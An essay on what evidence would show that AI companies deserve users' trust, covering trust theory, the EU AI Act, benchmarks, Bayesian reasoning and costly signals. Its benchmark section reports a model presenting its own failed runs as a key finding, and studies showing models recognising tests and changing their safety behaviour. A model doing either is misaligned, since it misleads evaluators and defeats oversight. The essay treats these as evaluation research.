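# What Evidence Would Show That AI Developers and Deployers Have Earned Users' Trust

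## What does it mean to earn a user's trust?

Trust in AI companies is a relation between people who use AI and the organisations that supply it. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build and train AI models or systems. Deployers put a system to use with customers, patients, staff or the public, as a bank does when it runs a chatbot for its account holders. One company can be both. Users hand these organisations personal data, money and some of their decisions, and can check very little of what happens next. They cannot see the training data or the company's contracts, and most would not understand a model's inner workings if the company published them.

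A company can deserve trust that people don't give it, and people can trust a company that is careless. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, therefore separate actual from perceived trustworthiness. They point out that engineers might program a system to be safe and reliable but cannot program people's trust in it. A company earns trust when it has the qualities that make it deserve trust and people trust it because of them.

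### Trust, reliance and confidence

Much of the psychological research on AI borrows its definition of trust from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it. Under this definition, trust requires the person to have something to lose.

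Willingness is an attitude, and acting on it is a further step, usually called reliance. Reliance means following a system's advice or using a company's service, whatever one feels about it. A customer whose bank has closed its last branch may rely on a chatbot that she distrusts. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural experiment in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their own judgements about as much in response to either. According to Mayer and colleagues, people take a risk if their trust exceeds the danger they see in the situation, which is why the same user may let an assistant choose a restaurant but not a pension fund.

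A person can be predictable without being trusted. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Everyone knows what this boss will do, so nobody brings bad news. Philosophers usually add that trust involves the other person's motives. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) takes from this literature the view that merely relying on someone means predicting their behaviour from past performance, while trusting them also means expecting something of their values and commitments. A person who trusts can therefore feel betrayed as well as disappointed.

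Confidence, by contrast, rests on safeguards outside the people someone is dealing with. A patient entering a hospital usually knows nothing about the staff's motives, but she can still expect decent treatment because she believes in the licensing rules, professional norms and laws that govern the hospital.

People need trust when they depend on something they can't check, so the more evidence users have, the less they need to trust. Someone who could inspect every payment an AI company received and every instruction it gave its model would have little left to take on trust. A company that publishes good evidence therefore partly replaces trust rather than building it. Users will still need some trust, because AI systems are too complex and autonomous for anyone to predict fully. Manzini and colleagues accordingly treat documentation as a signal of trustworthiness rather than full proof.

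Safeguards also make a company's character harder to judge. Mayer and colleagues note that a strong control system can inhibit the growth of trust, because people attribute good conduct to the controls. Good behavior under close inspection is enough for many purposes, but it gives users little evidence of how the company behaves when nobody is looking.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposals about what makes someone trustworthy to three qualities: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the skill to do the task, and it is specific to a domain, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important client. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is holding to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. If the principles didn't have to be acceptable,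 a party that consistently and openly pursued profit at any cost would count as having integrity.

Their example is a junior employee choosing a mentor. A mentor with integrity but no knowledge of the company cannot help. A highly skilled mentor with integrity who doesn't care about the junior may report mistakes the junior confesses, because that would benefit the company. A kind mentor who doesn't understand office politics may wreck the junior's career. Weakness in any of the three qualities can undermine trust, but each is a matter of degree, and some trust can survive a modest weakness in one.

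Applying the model to an AI company requires care, because Mayer and colleagues built it for one identifiable party trusting another inside an organisation and warn that it may not generalise. Benevolence is the hardest part to apply. A company that treats its users well because doing so is profitable is not benevolent in this sense, and it may stop when the incentive disappears. Mayer and colleagues also expect benevolence to matter more as two parties get to know each other, whereas people can judge integrity early, from third parties and from whether words match deeds. The user of a mass-market chatbot may never get past that early stage.

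In the model, a good or bad outcome changes how people see the other party's qualities, and so how much they trust that party next time. Experience can therefore correct mistaken trust only if people can recognise a bad outcome. A traveller whose assistant books a decent hotel at a somewhat inflated price will probably go home satisfied, unaware of having overpaid.

### The assistant and the company behind it

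That traveller resembles the central example in Manzini and colleagues, who study AI assistants that plan and act for a user. They argue that users place trust in both the assistant and its developer, and expect each to be competent and aligned with their own values and interests. Alignment here includes both benevolence and integrity from the older model. A user of a travel assistant can therefore ask four separate questions, about the competence and the alignment of both the assistant and its developer.

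| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Can it find and book a suitable hotel? | Does it rank hotels by what the user wants? |
| Developer | Can the company build such an assistant and protect the user's data? | Will the company put the user's interests first when a hotel chain offers money? |

Now suppose the user thinks of the assistant as a friend who knows her tastes, while the developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that "have paid for privileged access". The assistant understands her request and books a real room, and it is aligned with the developer. The problem lies in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, and a test of whether the assistant can book hotels would not find it. By contrast, a medical assistant trained on an internet forum where amateurs swap advice may fail by accident, giving dangerous answers that its developer never wanted.

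Manzini and colleagues want evidence at three levels. At the design level, the developer would test how the assistant behaves and how people respond to it, including whether a friendly manner leads them to assume wrongly that it is loyal to them. Organisational practice includes internal review bodies, testing teams independent of the people building the product, and verifiable claims, which are precise enough for an outsider to disprove if they are false. At the level of third-party governance, auditors, regulators and courts can check the company and give users redress. For the travel assistant, that might mean testing its rankings with and without a paying hotel, publishing a rule on commissions, and giving an inspector the right to read the contracts.

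All three are needed because design work cannot anticipate everything users will do with an assistant or settle what the company will do with the intimate data it collects. Internal practices also conflict with the company's commercial interests. And a company can improve its reputation as soon as it signs a set of principles, then suffer little if it later ignores them, a point the paper takes from earlier work.

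The paper's six authors all worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, so it is partly a developer's account of what developers owe. It is not especially lenient, since it argues that a company's own assurances are not enough. But the argument is philosophical and has no experimental support, and the paper does not specify how much evaluation would be sufficient.

### Justified trust and warranted trust

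There are two reasonable ways to judge whether a user was right to trust, and the first is to look at the user's evidence. Manzini and colleagues call trust justified when what the user knows gives good reason to believe the other party is trustworthy. They grant that what ultimately matters is whether the party really is trustworthy, but users can judge that only from the evidence they have.

A second approach looks at what causes trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) treats trust as the belief that an AI model will keep a particular contract, such as "this tool reads scans accurately". The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. A user's trust is warranted if that capability causes it, so that changing the capability could change the trust. Researchers could test this by measuring how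 much people trust a model, secretly making the model better or worse, and then measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust shows how much of it was warranted.

Their example is an attractive interface. Good models often come with attractive interfaces because well-funded projects tend to have both. But a user who trusts a model because of its interface would trust a worse model with the same interface just as much, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent and never makes a mistake in her use. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows that trust can be appropriate, in the sense of matching the system's actual quality, without being warranted.

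The two tests can give opposite results, as they do for Volkswagen, which Manzini and colleagues list among companies that betrayed their customers. Before the scandal broke in 2015, the buyer of an affected diesel car could point to the official emissions test it had passed. This was good evidence, so trust based on it was justified. But software in the car detected the test and reduced emissions while it ran. The car would have passed whether it was clean or dirty, so the buyer's trust did not depend on the car being clean and was unwarranted.

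The reverse is also possible, though the example is a little contrived: a user's trust can respond to an assistant's quality without being justified. A woman's nephew might test AI assistants every month and leave only the best one on her phone without telling her. She trusts whichever assistant she finds there but could not give a reason. If it got worse, her nephew would remove it, and she would stop trusting it.

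Jacovi and Miller do not extend their definition to developers. They treat trust in a developer as trust between people, which is complicated by intentions and bad luck. For example, someone able and willing to keep a promise may fall ill and break it. They therefore think that whether such trust is warranted is an ill-defined question. This seems too cautious, because we can ask whether any evidence about a company would have looked different if the company had been careless or dishonest, and the Volkswagen certificate shows why we should. A workable standard for companies, drawing on each test, is that trust is warranted if it rests on good evidence of trustworthiness and would fall if the company were not trustworthy.

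### Is it a mistake to trust a machine?

Some philosophers think that talk of trustworthy AI is confused. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the idea "conceptual nonsense". *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the reasoning before disputing it. On this view, something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or a sense of moral obligation. AI systems have none of these, so the concept does not apply to them, and they can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

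The argument is valid, and Zanotti and colleagues accept its second premise for current systems, so whether it succeeds depends on the first. Someone who thinks trust is only a judgement about how likely a thing is to perform can reject that premise, but then struggles to say how trust differs from relying on a laptop battery. Zanotti and colleagues would keep trust in AI as a separate notion that shares a core with trust between people. *Caveat Usor*, a conference abstract, proposes that one kind of trust is an attitude of no longer questioning whether a thing is doing its job, which people can take towards a machine. Simion and Kelp reply that artefacts have functions, that functions bring norms, and that in this sense an artefact can have obligations. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses their reply without endorsing it.

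In a preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This shows how people think and talk, but not that they are right.

For users of AI products, the most helpful answer is that trusting the machine can mean trusting the people who designed, tested and sold it. These people have motives and can make and break promises. This view also keeps responsibility with them. Everett and colleagues report a worry that describing AI as a trustworthy agent shifts blame from developers to their systems.

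In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) argues that people already make a category error about companies by treating them as friends when they are services. He thinks corporations are as immoral as they can get away with being. In his view, users need "social trust", the reliability that laws and security technology produce among strangers, which is close to what Manzini and colleagues call confidence. Schneier's view of corporations is too bleak, since companies under similar laws do not all behave alike. But he is right that goodwill is a poor basis for trusting a corporation. Commitments are a better one, because outsiders can sometimes find out whether a company has kept them.

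### Who answers for what

More than one company is often behind an AI product. Suppose a travel agency builds its booking assistant on another firm's model. The developer may have trained the model well, but the agency may instruct it to push hotels that pay commission. Or the agency may be scrupulous, but the model might invent cancellation policies. Manzini and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands". The developer controls the model but cannot foresee every use of it, while the deployer knows the use but may have no access to the model itself. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, said developers have "primary" responsibility in some sense, but that firms buying their models can and will ignore even effective safety measures.

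The European Union's AI Act is one attempt to divide responsibility between developers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines providers as those who develop a system, or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name. It defines deployers as those who use a system under their own authority for professional purposes. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must make sure the system meets the legal requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions, appoint competent people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it runs and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor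 and the authorities. It must also tell people when certain listed kinds of high-risk system make decisions about them or help to make them.

A deployer also becomes a provider under the European Commission's *Article 25* if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer treated as the provider, but it must give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It doesn't have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, so the company that knows the model best may have no duty under this article to share what it knows. The CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reports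 that the rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems only from 2 December 2027.

Until then, and to some extent afterwards, the travel agency's customer needs evidence about both the developer and the agency, because she can't learn who is paying the agency from the developer's record, even if that record is spotless.

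## Why are tests of capability not enough?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The tester gives the model a set of tasks, such as maths problems, faulty software to repair or online forms to fill in, and marks the results against an answer key or a marking scheme. A benchmark is a standard set of such tasks that lets people compare models. A benchmark could show whether the travel assistant described earlier can find and book a suitable hotel.

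If an AI assistant books the right hotel 95 times out of 100, its user still doesn't know whether the company that runs it takes commission from hotels, what the company does with her passport details, whether a manager overruled a warning before the release, or whether the company would admit a mistake and refund her. The score would be the same whatever the answers were. If she trusts the company because of the score, her trust is unwarranted, because it would not fall if the company were careless or greedy.

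The product may also change after the test. Even if the model stays the same, a company can change the model's standing instructions, relax a filter, connect a new tool or send some users' questions to a different model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent inspection of the companies that build the most capable models, calls this "configuration drift". An accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of the test.

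### Benchmark scores and real work

Scores are imperfect evidence even of competence. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Its scale is arbitrary, set by placing two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone, so a programmer who relied on the overall score would choose the weaker model for her work. The two-point overall gap is also small, and Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), puts Fable 5.1 at 166, the same score Lee gives Astra.

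Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

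*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including these newer ones. None met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. So topping the index did not mean that a model could do this work unaided. But the tasks were few and came from one organisation, and Epoch had already dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Dropping that task lowers the scores of models that would have passed it.

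A model that leads overall can still be weak in one field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering. A user therefore needs a test that resembles her own use of the product.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks overstate what models can do at work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to mark, and they often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than what people can do. Companies also sometimes train models specifically to do well on these tests. A leaderboard from Mercor, a company that sells evaluations and training data, is consistent with this. Mercor extended GDPval, OpenAI's public benchmark of professional tasks. Of the five models it lists, Claude Fable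 5 came last on the public version with 78.6% and first on the extended one with 65.3%, while Grok 4.6 fell from first, with 86.0%, to third, with 61.8%. Harder tasks could explain why every score fell, but they explain the change of order less easily. However, Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are inadequate.

Benchmarks can also be badly made. Mantell and Stewart report that in its latest reviews, Epoch rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others.

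### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use, drawn from AI conversations and coding sessions. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

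Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether a model can spot a test when asked. The same model may never consider the question unprompted. It is also uncertain what the models detect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using only the internal activity of each of six openly available models. But much of the difference may be in format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) varied the format and purpose of prompts independently, so that some real requests looked like exam questions. The score for one Google model, Gemma 2 9B, fell from 0.68 to 0.51, which is no better than guessing.

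There is better evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested, and this changed the models' safety-relevant behaviour. These studies are valuable because the researchers altered the suspected cause directly.

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests and varied the wording. The models complied with 18.0% of the requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. The second drop makes it harder to attribute the first to models behaving well because they are being tested. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by 30 percentage points in one of them. Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks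 give an optimistic picture of safety, but their figures better support a weaker claim, that a sentence of framing can substantially change a safety result in either direction.

In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) describe the difficulty of protecting safety tests from deception as the "Volkswagen problem". The comparison works from the buyer's side, because in both cases a product can pass an official test and behave differently afterwards. It is less fair to AI companies, because Volkswagen's cars contained software that detected the test, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. A developer that discovers this can still choose whether to tell its users. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish a measure of test recognition alongside their safety results.

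### Safety scores that track capability

Developers also publish scores on safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether these benchmarks measure anything that capability benchmarks don't. They used the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks to find the single dimension along which the models differed most. This dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

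Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that developers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with a composite capability score. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another. This comparison slightly exaggerates how closely MT-Bench tracked capability, because a composite score is less noisy than a single test and so tends to correlate better with other tests. Even so, someone who already knew a model's capability score would have learned little from its MT-Bench result.

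Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. Gains in capability may still make a model safer, since one that understands instructions better will probably cause fewer accidents. But they don't show that the developer made any special effort to make the model safe, and they could also make it more dangerous if someone misuses it.

The models in that study are long out of date, and the exact correlations may be too. Researchers have since tried to build better benchmarks. In 2025 Ren and others published MASK, which is designed to separate honesty from accuracy, since a model that knows the right answer can still give a false one. BenchRisk, a project that Rozenshtein and Brundage discuss, examines the limitations of safety benchmarks. Users would learn more about the model from better benchmarks, but still nothing about its developer's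 commissions or refunds.

### From the model to the company

The Institute for Advanced Study's *AI Accountability*, a June 2023 set of recommendations to the US Department of Commerce, states that AI systems are not inherently trustworthy and that designers and deployers must demonstrate that their products are safe and effective. Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that inspectors should primarily assess the company as a whole.

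They argue that an inspector who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company. A developer runs many models at once, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so a well-controlled flagship model may behave better than the rest. Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may help with it when other software splits the work into many small steps. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its internal systems exposed, so that a thief could copy the model and run it without the safeguards.

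Brundage and colleagues would therefore have inspectors look at models, computing hardware and governance together. Governance includes who can stop a release, how the company responds to incidents and whether staff describe a habit of cutting corners. Looking at governance also helps an inspector judge the other evidence, because a safety report is more believable if its writers had no reason to fear giving bad news.

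The argument about where errors come from is persuasive, but Brundage and colleagues do not test whether assessing companies predicts harm better than testing models. Brundage also has a stake in the answer, because after leaving OpenAI he founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

Academic research on AI trustworthiness has only partly examined the institutions that develop AI. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work from AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on AI ethics. Of the 235 papers from 2018 to 2025 that used the word "trustworthiness", it kept the 43 that helped to explain or measure the concept. Transparency came up in 21 of these, accountability in 12 and safety in only three. Thirty-four described no method for checking that their claims or measures of trustworthiness were sound. Twelve examined the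 trustworthiness of the institutions that develop AI, and the review concludes that researchers have neglected corporate governance and market incentives.

Transparency was a far more common theme than technical performance, so these figures do not show a field obsessed with capability. But transparency about how a model reaches an answer is still a fact about the model. The review may also undercount research on companies, because a paper can discuss corporate accountability without using the word "trustworthiness". The review's clearest sign of a shift is that accountability has recently become a more common topic in the larger set of 235 papers.

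People who assess AI professionally have gone further in arguing for broader assessments than in carrying them out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count this among the first real audits. New disclosure laws in California and New York also place duties on developers. But when Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments as of December 2025, they found that most concentrated on what models can do and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deception. Few assessors looked at governance or safety culture, most had no more access than an ordinary user, and assessments were generally one-off.

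Little in the publicity for new models suggests that priorities have changed since then. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7% for the previous model. A launch page is an advertisement, so this is weak evidence of priorities, but it does show what OpenAI expects customers to care about. Epoch's hand-marked tests are better than older benchmarks, but they too assess the model and not the company.

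### What capability tests do well

A good result on a capability test is not enough reason to rely on a product, because it doesn't show how the company behaves. Customers are still right to care about competence, since a bad result on a relevant test is enough reason not to rely on a product for that task, however admirable its maker. An honest travel company, for example, does not deserve their business if its assistant books rooms that don't exist.

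Capability tests are also easier to repeat than judgements of conduct. Anyone with access to a model and the test questions can rerun a benchmark, often without the developer's permission. People have to work harder to agree about qualitative material. When three of the researchers in Mehrotra's team independently classified a quarter of their papers, their agreement was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They reached 0.91 after about two months of discussion and reclassification. Assessors of a firm's integrity would probably find agreement at least as hard as these researchers did when sorting papers.

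Volkswagen's cars passed their emissions tests every time, which shows that a repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. But mistakes are easier to find when a test can be repeated. Nayan and colleagues first marked their models' answers by searching for keywords, and only one of 140 comparisons showed a significant effect of framing. When they had another AI model mark the same answers, 21 comparisons did. They could correct the first result because they still had the answers. An outsider who doubts a company's account of why it released a model usually has nothing comparable to re-examine, unless someone inside kept a record and is willing to share it.

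## What makes a piece of evidence count?

Outsiders can seldom check a company's conduct by repeating it, as they can with a benchmark, but they can still judge the strength of the evidence about it. Evidence counts in a company's favour to the degree that a trustworthy company is more likely to produce it than an untrustworthy one. The Volkswagen emissions certificate had no value as evidence by this standard, because cars that polluted more than the rules allowed also passed.

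The test calls for two estimates: how likely a responsible company is to produce the evidence, and how likely an irresponsible one is. The second is easy to forget. A responsible company will probably publish a statement of ethical principles, but so will an irresponsible one, because the statement takes almost no effort to write.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a belief of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, states the rule in this form:

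posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds that a company is trustworthy before the evidence arrives, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the company is trustworthy, divided by its probability if the company is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence distinguishes between competing hypotheses through this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

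Suppose a user thinks a company is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, not measured. A trustworthy company would publish ethical principles with probability 0.95, and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.90. The ratio is about 1.06, so publication raises her belief that the company is trustworthy from 50% to about 51%. A trustworthy company would keep a promise when doing so hurts its interests with probability 0.8, and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.2. If she starts again from 50% and sees the company keep such a promise, her odds are multiplied by 4 and her belief rises to 80%. A trustworthy company would break a similar promise with probability 0.2, and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.8, so if the company then breaks one, her odds are divided by 4 and her belief returns to 50%.

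Evidence that is easy to produce can matter more when it is missing than when it is present. With the same numbers, publishing no principles would halve the company's odds of being trustworthy and lower her belief from 50% to 33%. One breach can also outweigh several kept promises. If trustworthy companies kept such promises 99 times in 100 and untrustworthy ones half the time, a kept promise would only double the odds, while a breach would divide them by 50. A year without a rare kind of accident has a ratio close to 1, because a careless company would probably get through the year without one too.

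The user's prior belief also matters. If she thinks only one company in ten is trustworthy, her prior odds are 1 to 9, and the same costly promise raises her confidence in the company to 31% instead of 80%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still disagree about the company.

Sorting companies into trustworthy and untrustworthy is a simplification, since trustworthiness comes in degrees and depends on the task. This does less harm when the question is narrow, such as whether a company will keep customers' conversations out of its training data. Even then, precise figures are seldom available. But we don't need them to recognize that evidence is weak if a dishonest company would have done the same thing.

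### Claims that outsiders can check

A kept promise can change a user's belief only if somebody can tell that the company kept it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that people can assess using evidence and arguments. Its sample claims range from a promise to follow a specified data-use protocol to a promise to "act in a way that aligns with society's interests". Hardly anything a company did could show that it had broken the second promise, because almost any conduct fits somebody's view of society's interests.

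Another of their samples is a promise to "assess and report any harmful societal impacts" of the company's AI systems. It sounds firm, but the company can decide for itself what is harmful, when to report it and to whom. Here is one way to rewrite it:

> Within 30 days of confirming that one of our public models contributed to a serious injury, we will publish an account of what happened. Every six months, an outside auditor will compare these accounts with our full internal incident log and publish any omissions.

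The promise would now be shown false if a confirmed injury had been in the log for 31 days without a published account, or if the company refused to let the auditor see the log. The new version is more precise but narrower, because it covers only serious injuries. A company could also evade it by never "confirming" an injury, so a better draft would set a deadline for investigating complaints.

Brundage and Avin's team borrow a method from safety engineering that separates a claim, its evidence, and the argument connecting them. Setting out the argument makes it easier to see where the evidence could fail. In the rewritten promise, the claim is that the company reports every confirmed injury, and the evidence is the match between the log and the published accounts. The argument is that a match shows complete reporting, which holds only if staff enter every injury in the log. If managers can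 delete entries, the auditor may find a perfect match even when the company hides half its injuries.

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), published in *Science*, updated this work. By then more than 80 organisations had published AI ethics principles, but these often didn't explain how a company would do what it promised. The paper proposes seven ways to help developers earn trust "if they are trustworthy", including records that an auditor can follow, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and the sharing of incidents. Because a developer that reports its own incidents may damage its reputation while its rivals stay silent, the paper suggests anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party as one remedy. This could help the whole industry learn from accidents, but it wouldn't help users choose between companies, because they couldn't tell which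 company was responsible for which accident.

Both papers acknowledge limits to checking claims. Brundage and colleagues accept that some important claims cannot be verified and that governments still need to align developers' incentives with the public interest. Avin and colleagues leave motives mostly outside their proposals. A long record of accurate statements is valuable because it shows that people can believe what a company says, but the company may never have faced a situation in which honesty was against its interests.

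### Signals that a dishonest company would not send

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how governments and companies can reveal their intentions in AI. Its central idea is the costly signal, a statement or action that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. The report describes four kinds of costly signal and gives examples of each.

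| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Publicly committing to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | Investing heavily in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Over time, whatever it does later | Continuing to verify AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though later conduct can win some of it back | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

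The definition suits tied hands better than sunk costs. A company that builds a testing laboratory has spent the money even if it then ignores every result. A large expense is therefore informative only if an honest sender would take it on and a dishonest one would not.

Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, model when a signal can separate trustworthy people from untrustworthy ones. In their game, one player decides whether to trust another, who can honour the trust or abuse it. Some of the players asking for trust expect a long relationship and others expect a short one. A signal separates them if it costs more than the short-term player would gain from a single abuse, but less than the long-term player would gain from lasting cooperation. If an abuse would bring in £10 million and an honest relationship £50 million, a signal costing £20 million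 would separate them. A dishonest company would be willing to pay £5 million, and even an honest company wouldn't pay £60 million. Their everyday example is a used-car dealer who can't afford to offer a three-year guarantee because he knows his cars are bad.

When Przepiorka and Diekmann ran the game in laboratories in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland, the chance to signal did not raise overall trust, and lowered it under some conditions. They attribute this to the many short-term players who honoured trust anyway, for unselfish reasons. Costly signals may therefore be most useful where trustworthy partners are scarce. However, the players were individuals, and it is riskier to assume that companies would be similarly unselfish.

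Sunk costs look especially doubtful as evidence when the gains from deception are large. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from being believed, because it can then dominate its rivals. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would. The same reasoning applies to companies, although courts and competitors constrain them in ways that they don't constrain states. A company that plans to exploit its users once they depend on it has a strong reason to fund an impressive safety institute now.

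Money a company has already spent can count as evidence if the company would have to spend it again after cheating. In a model in Cabral's *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (2005), buyers trust only sellers who spent heavily to launch their names. A seller who cheats must abandon its name and pay to launch a new one, which deters cheating. This applies to an AI company only if users would abandon its name after a scandal and stay away.

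A promise that ties a company's hands is better evidence if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. The penalty must also still matter when the company is tempted to break the promise. Patell and Guest note that a state with overwhelming power might stop caring about its reputation abroad. Similarly, a public pledge only weakly constrains a company if its customers have nowhere else to go.

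Signals also become less reliable over time. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) argues that a statement of commitment can signal ethical intent only if it reliably goes with ethical behaviour. Once customers or regulators start rewarding a signal, companies have a reason to produce it without the behaviour. Demanding more expensive signals creates another problem, because an honest company may be unable to afford them and still compete. For example, a small developer may have no testing laboratory simply because it lacks the money.

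For these reasons, conduct that nobody meant as a signal can be especially informative. *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Székely, 2014) reports an experiment designed around this distinction. People decided how generous to be without knowing that their choices would be revealed. Later partners then learned roughly how generous they had been before deciding whether to trust them. An AI company's equivalent might be an old internal email that comes out in a lawsuit, because its author had no reason to try to impress customers.

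### When past conduct predicts future conduct

A good record can come from scruples or from self-interest, and the two can look the same until the incentives change. Cabral uses "reputation" for a belief about what someone is, and "trust" for an expectation about what someone will do, which may rest on incentives alone.

Cabral's simplest model shows how abruptly that can happen. A buyer pays £1 for a product that she cannot inspect first. Making a product that works costs the seller 60p, so honesty earns 40p a year. Cheating earns £1 now and nothing afterwards, because buyers stop buying. If the seller values next year's £1 at 90p today, the stream of honest earnings is worth £0.40 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = £4, so honesty is the better choice. If the seller expects to go out of business and values next year's £1 at only 50p, the stream is worth 80p, and cheating is more profitable. Honesty is more profitable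 whenever the seller values next year's £1 at more than the cost of making the product properly. Until the seller cheats, its record is equally spotless in both cases.

Even an honest seller's products sometimes fail. Cabral shows that if buyers left forever after one failure, no seller would survive, but if they never left, sellers would have no reason to make an effort. Leaving for a while can be enough to motivate them. A trustworthy company can therefore have a single bad outcome, though a user should ask how often an honest company would have had one.

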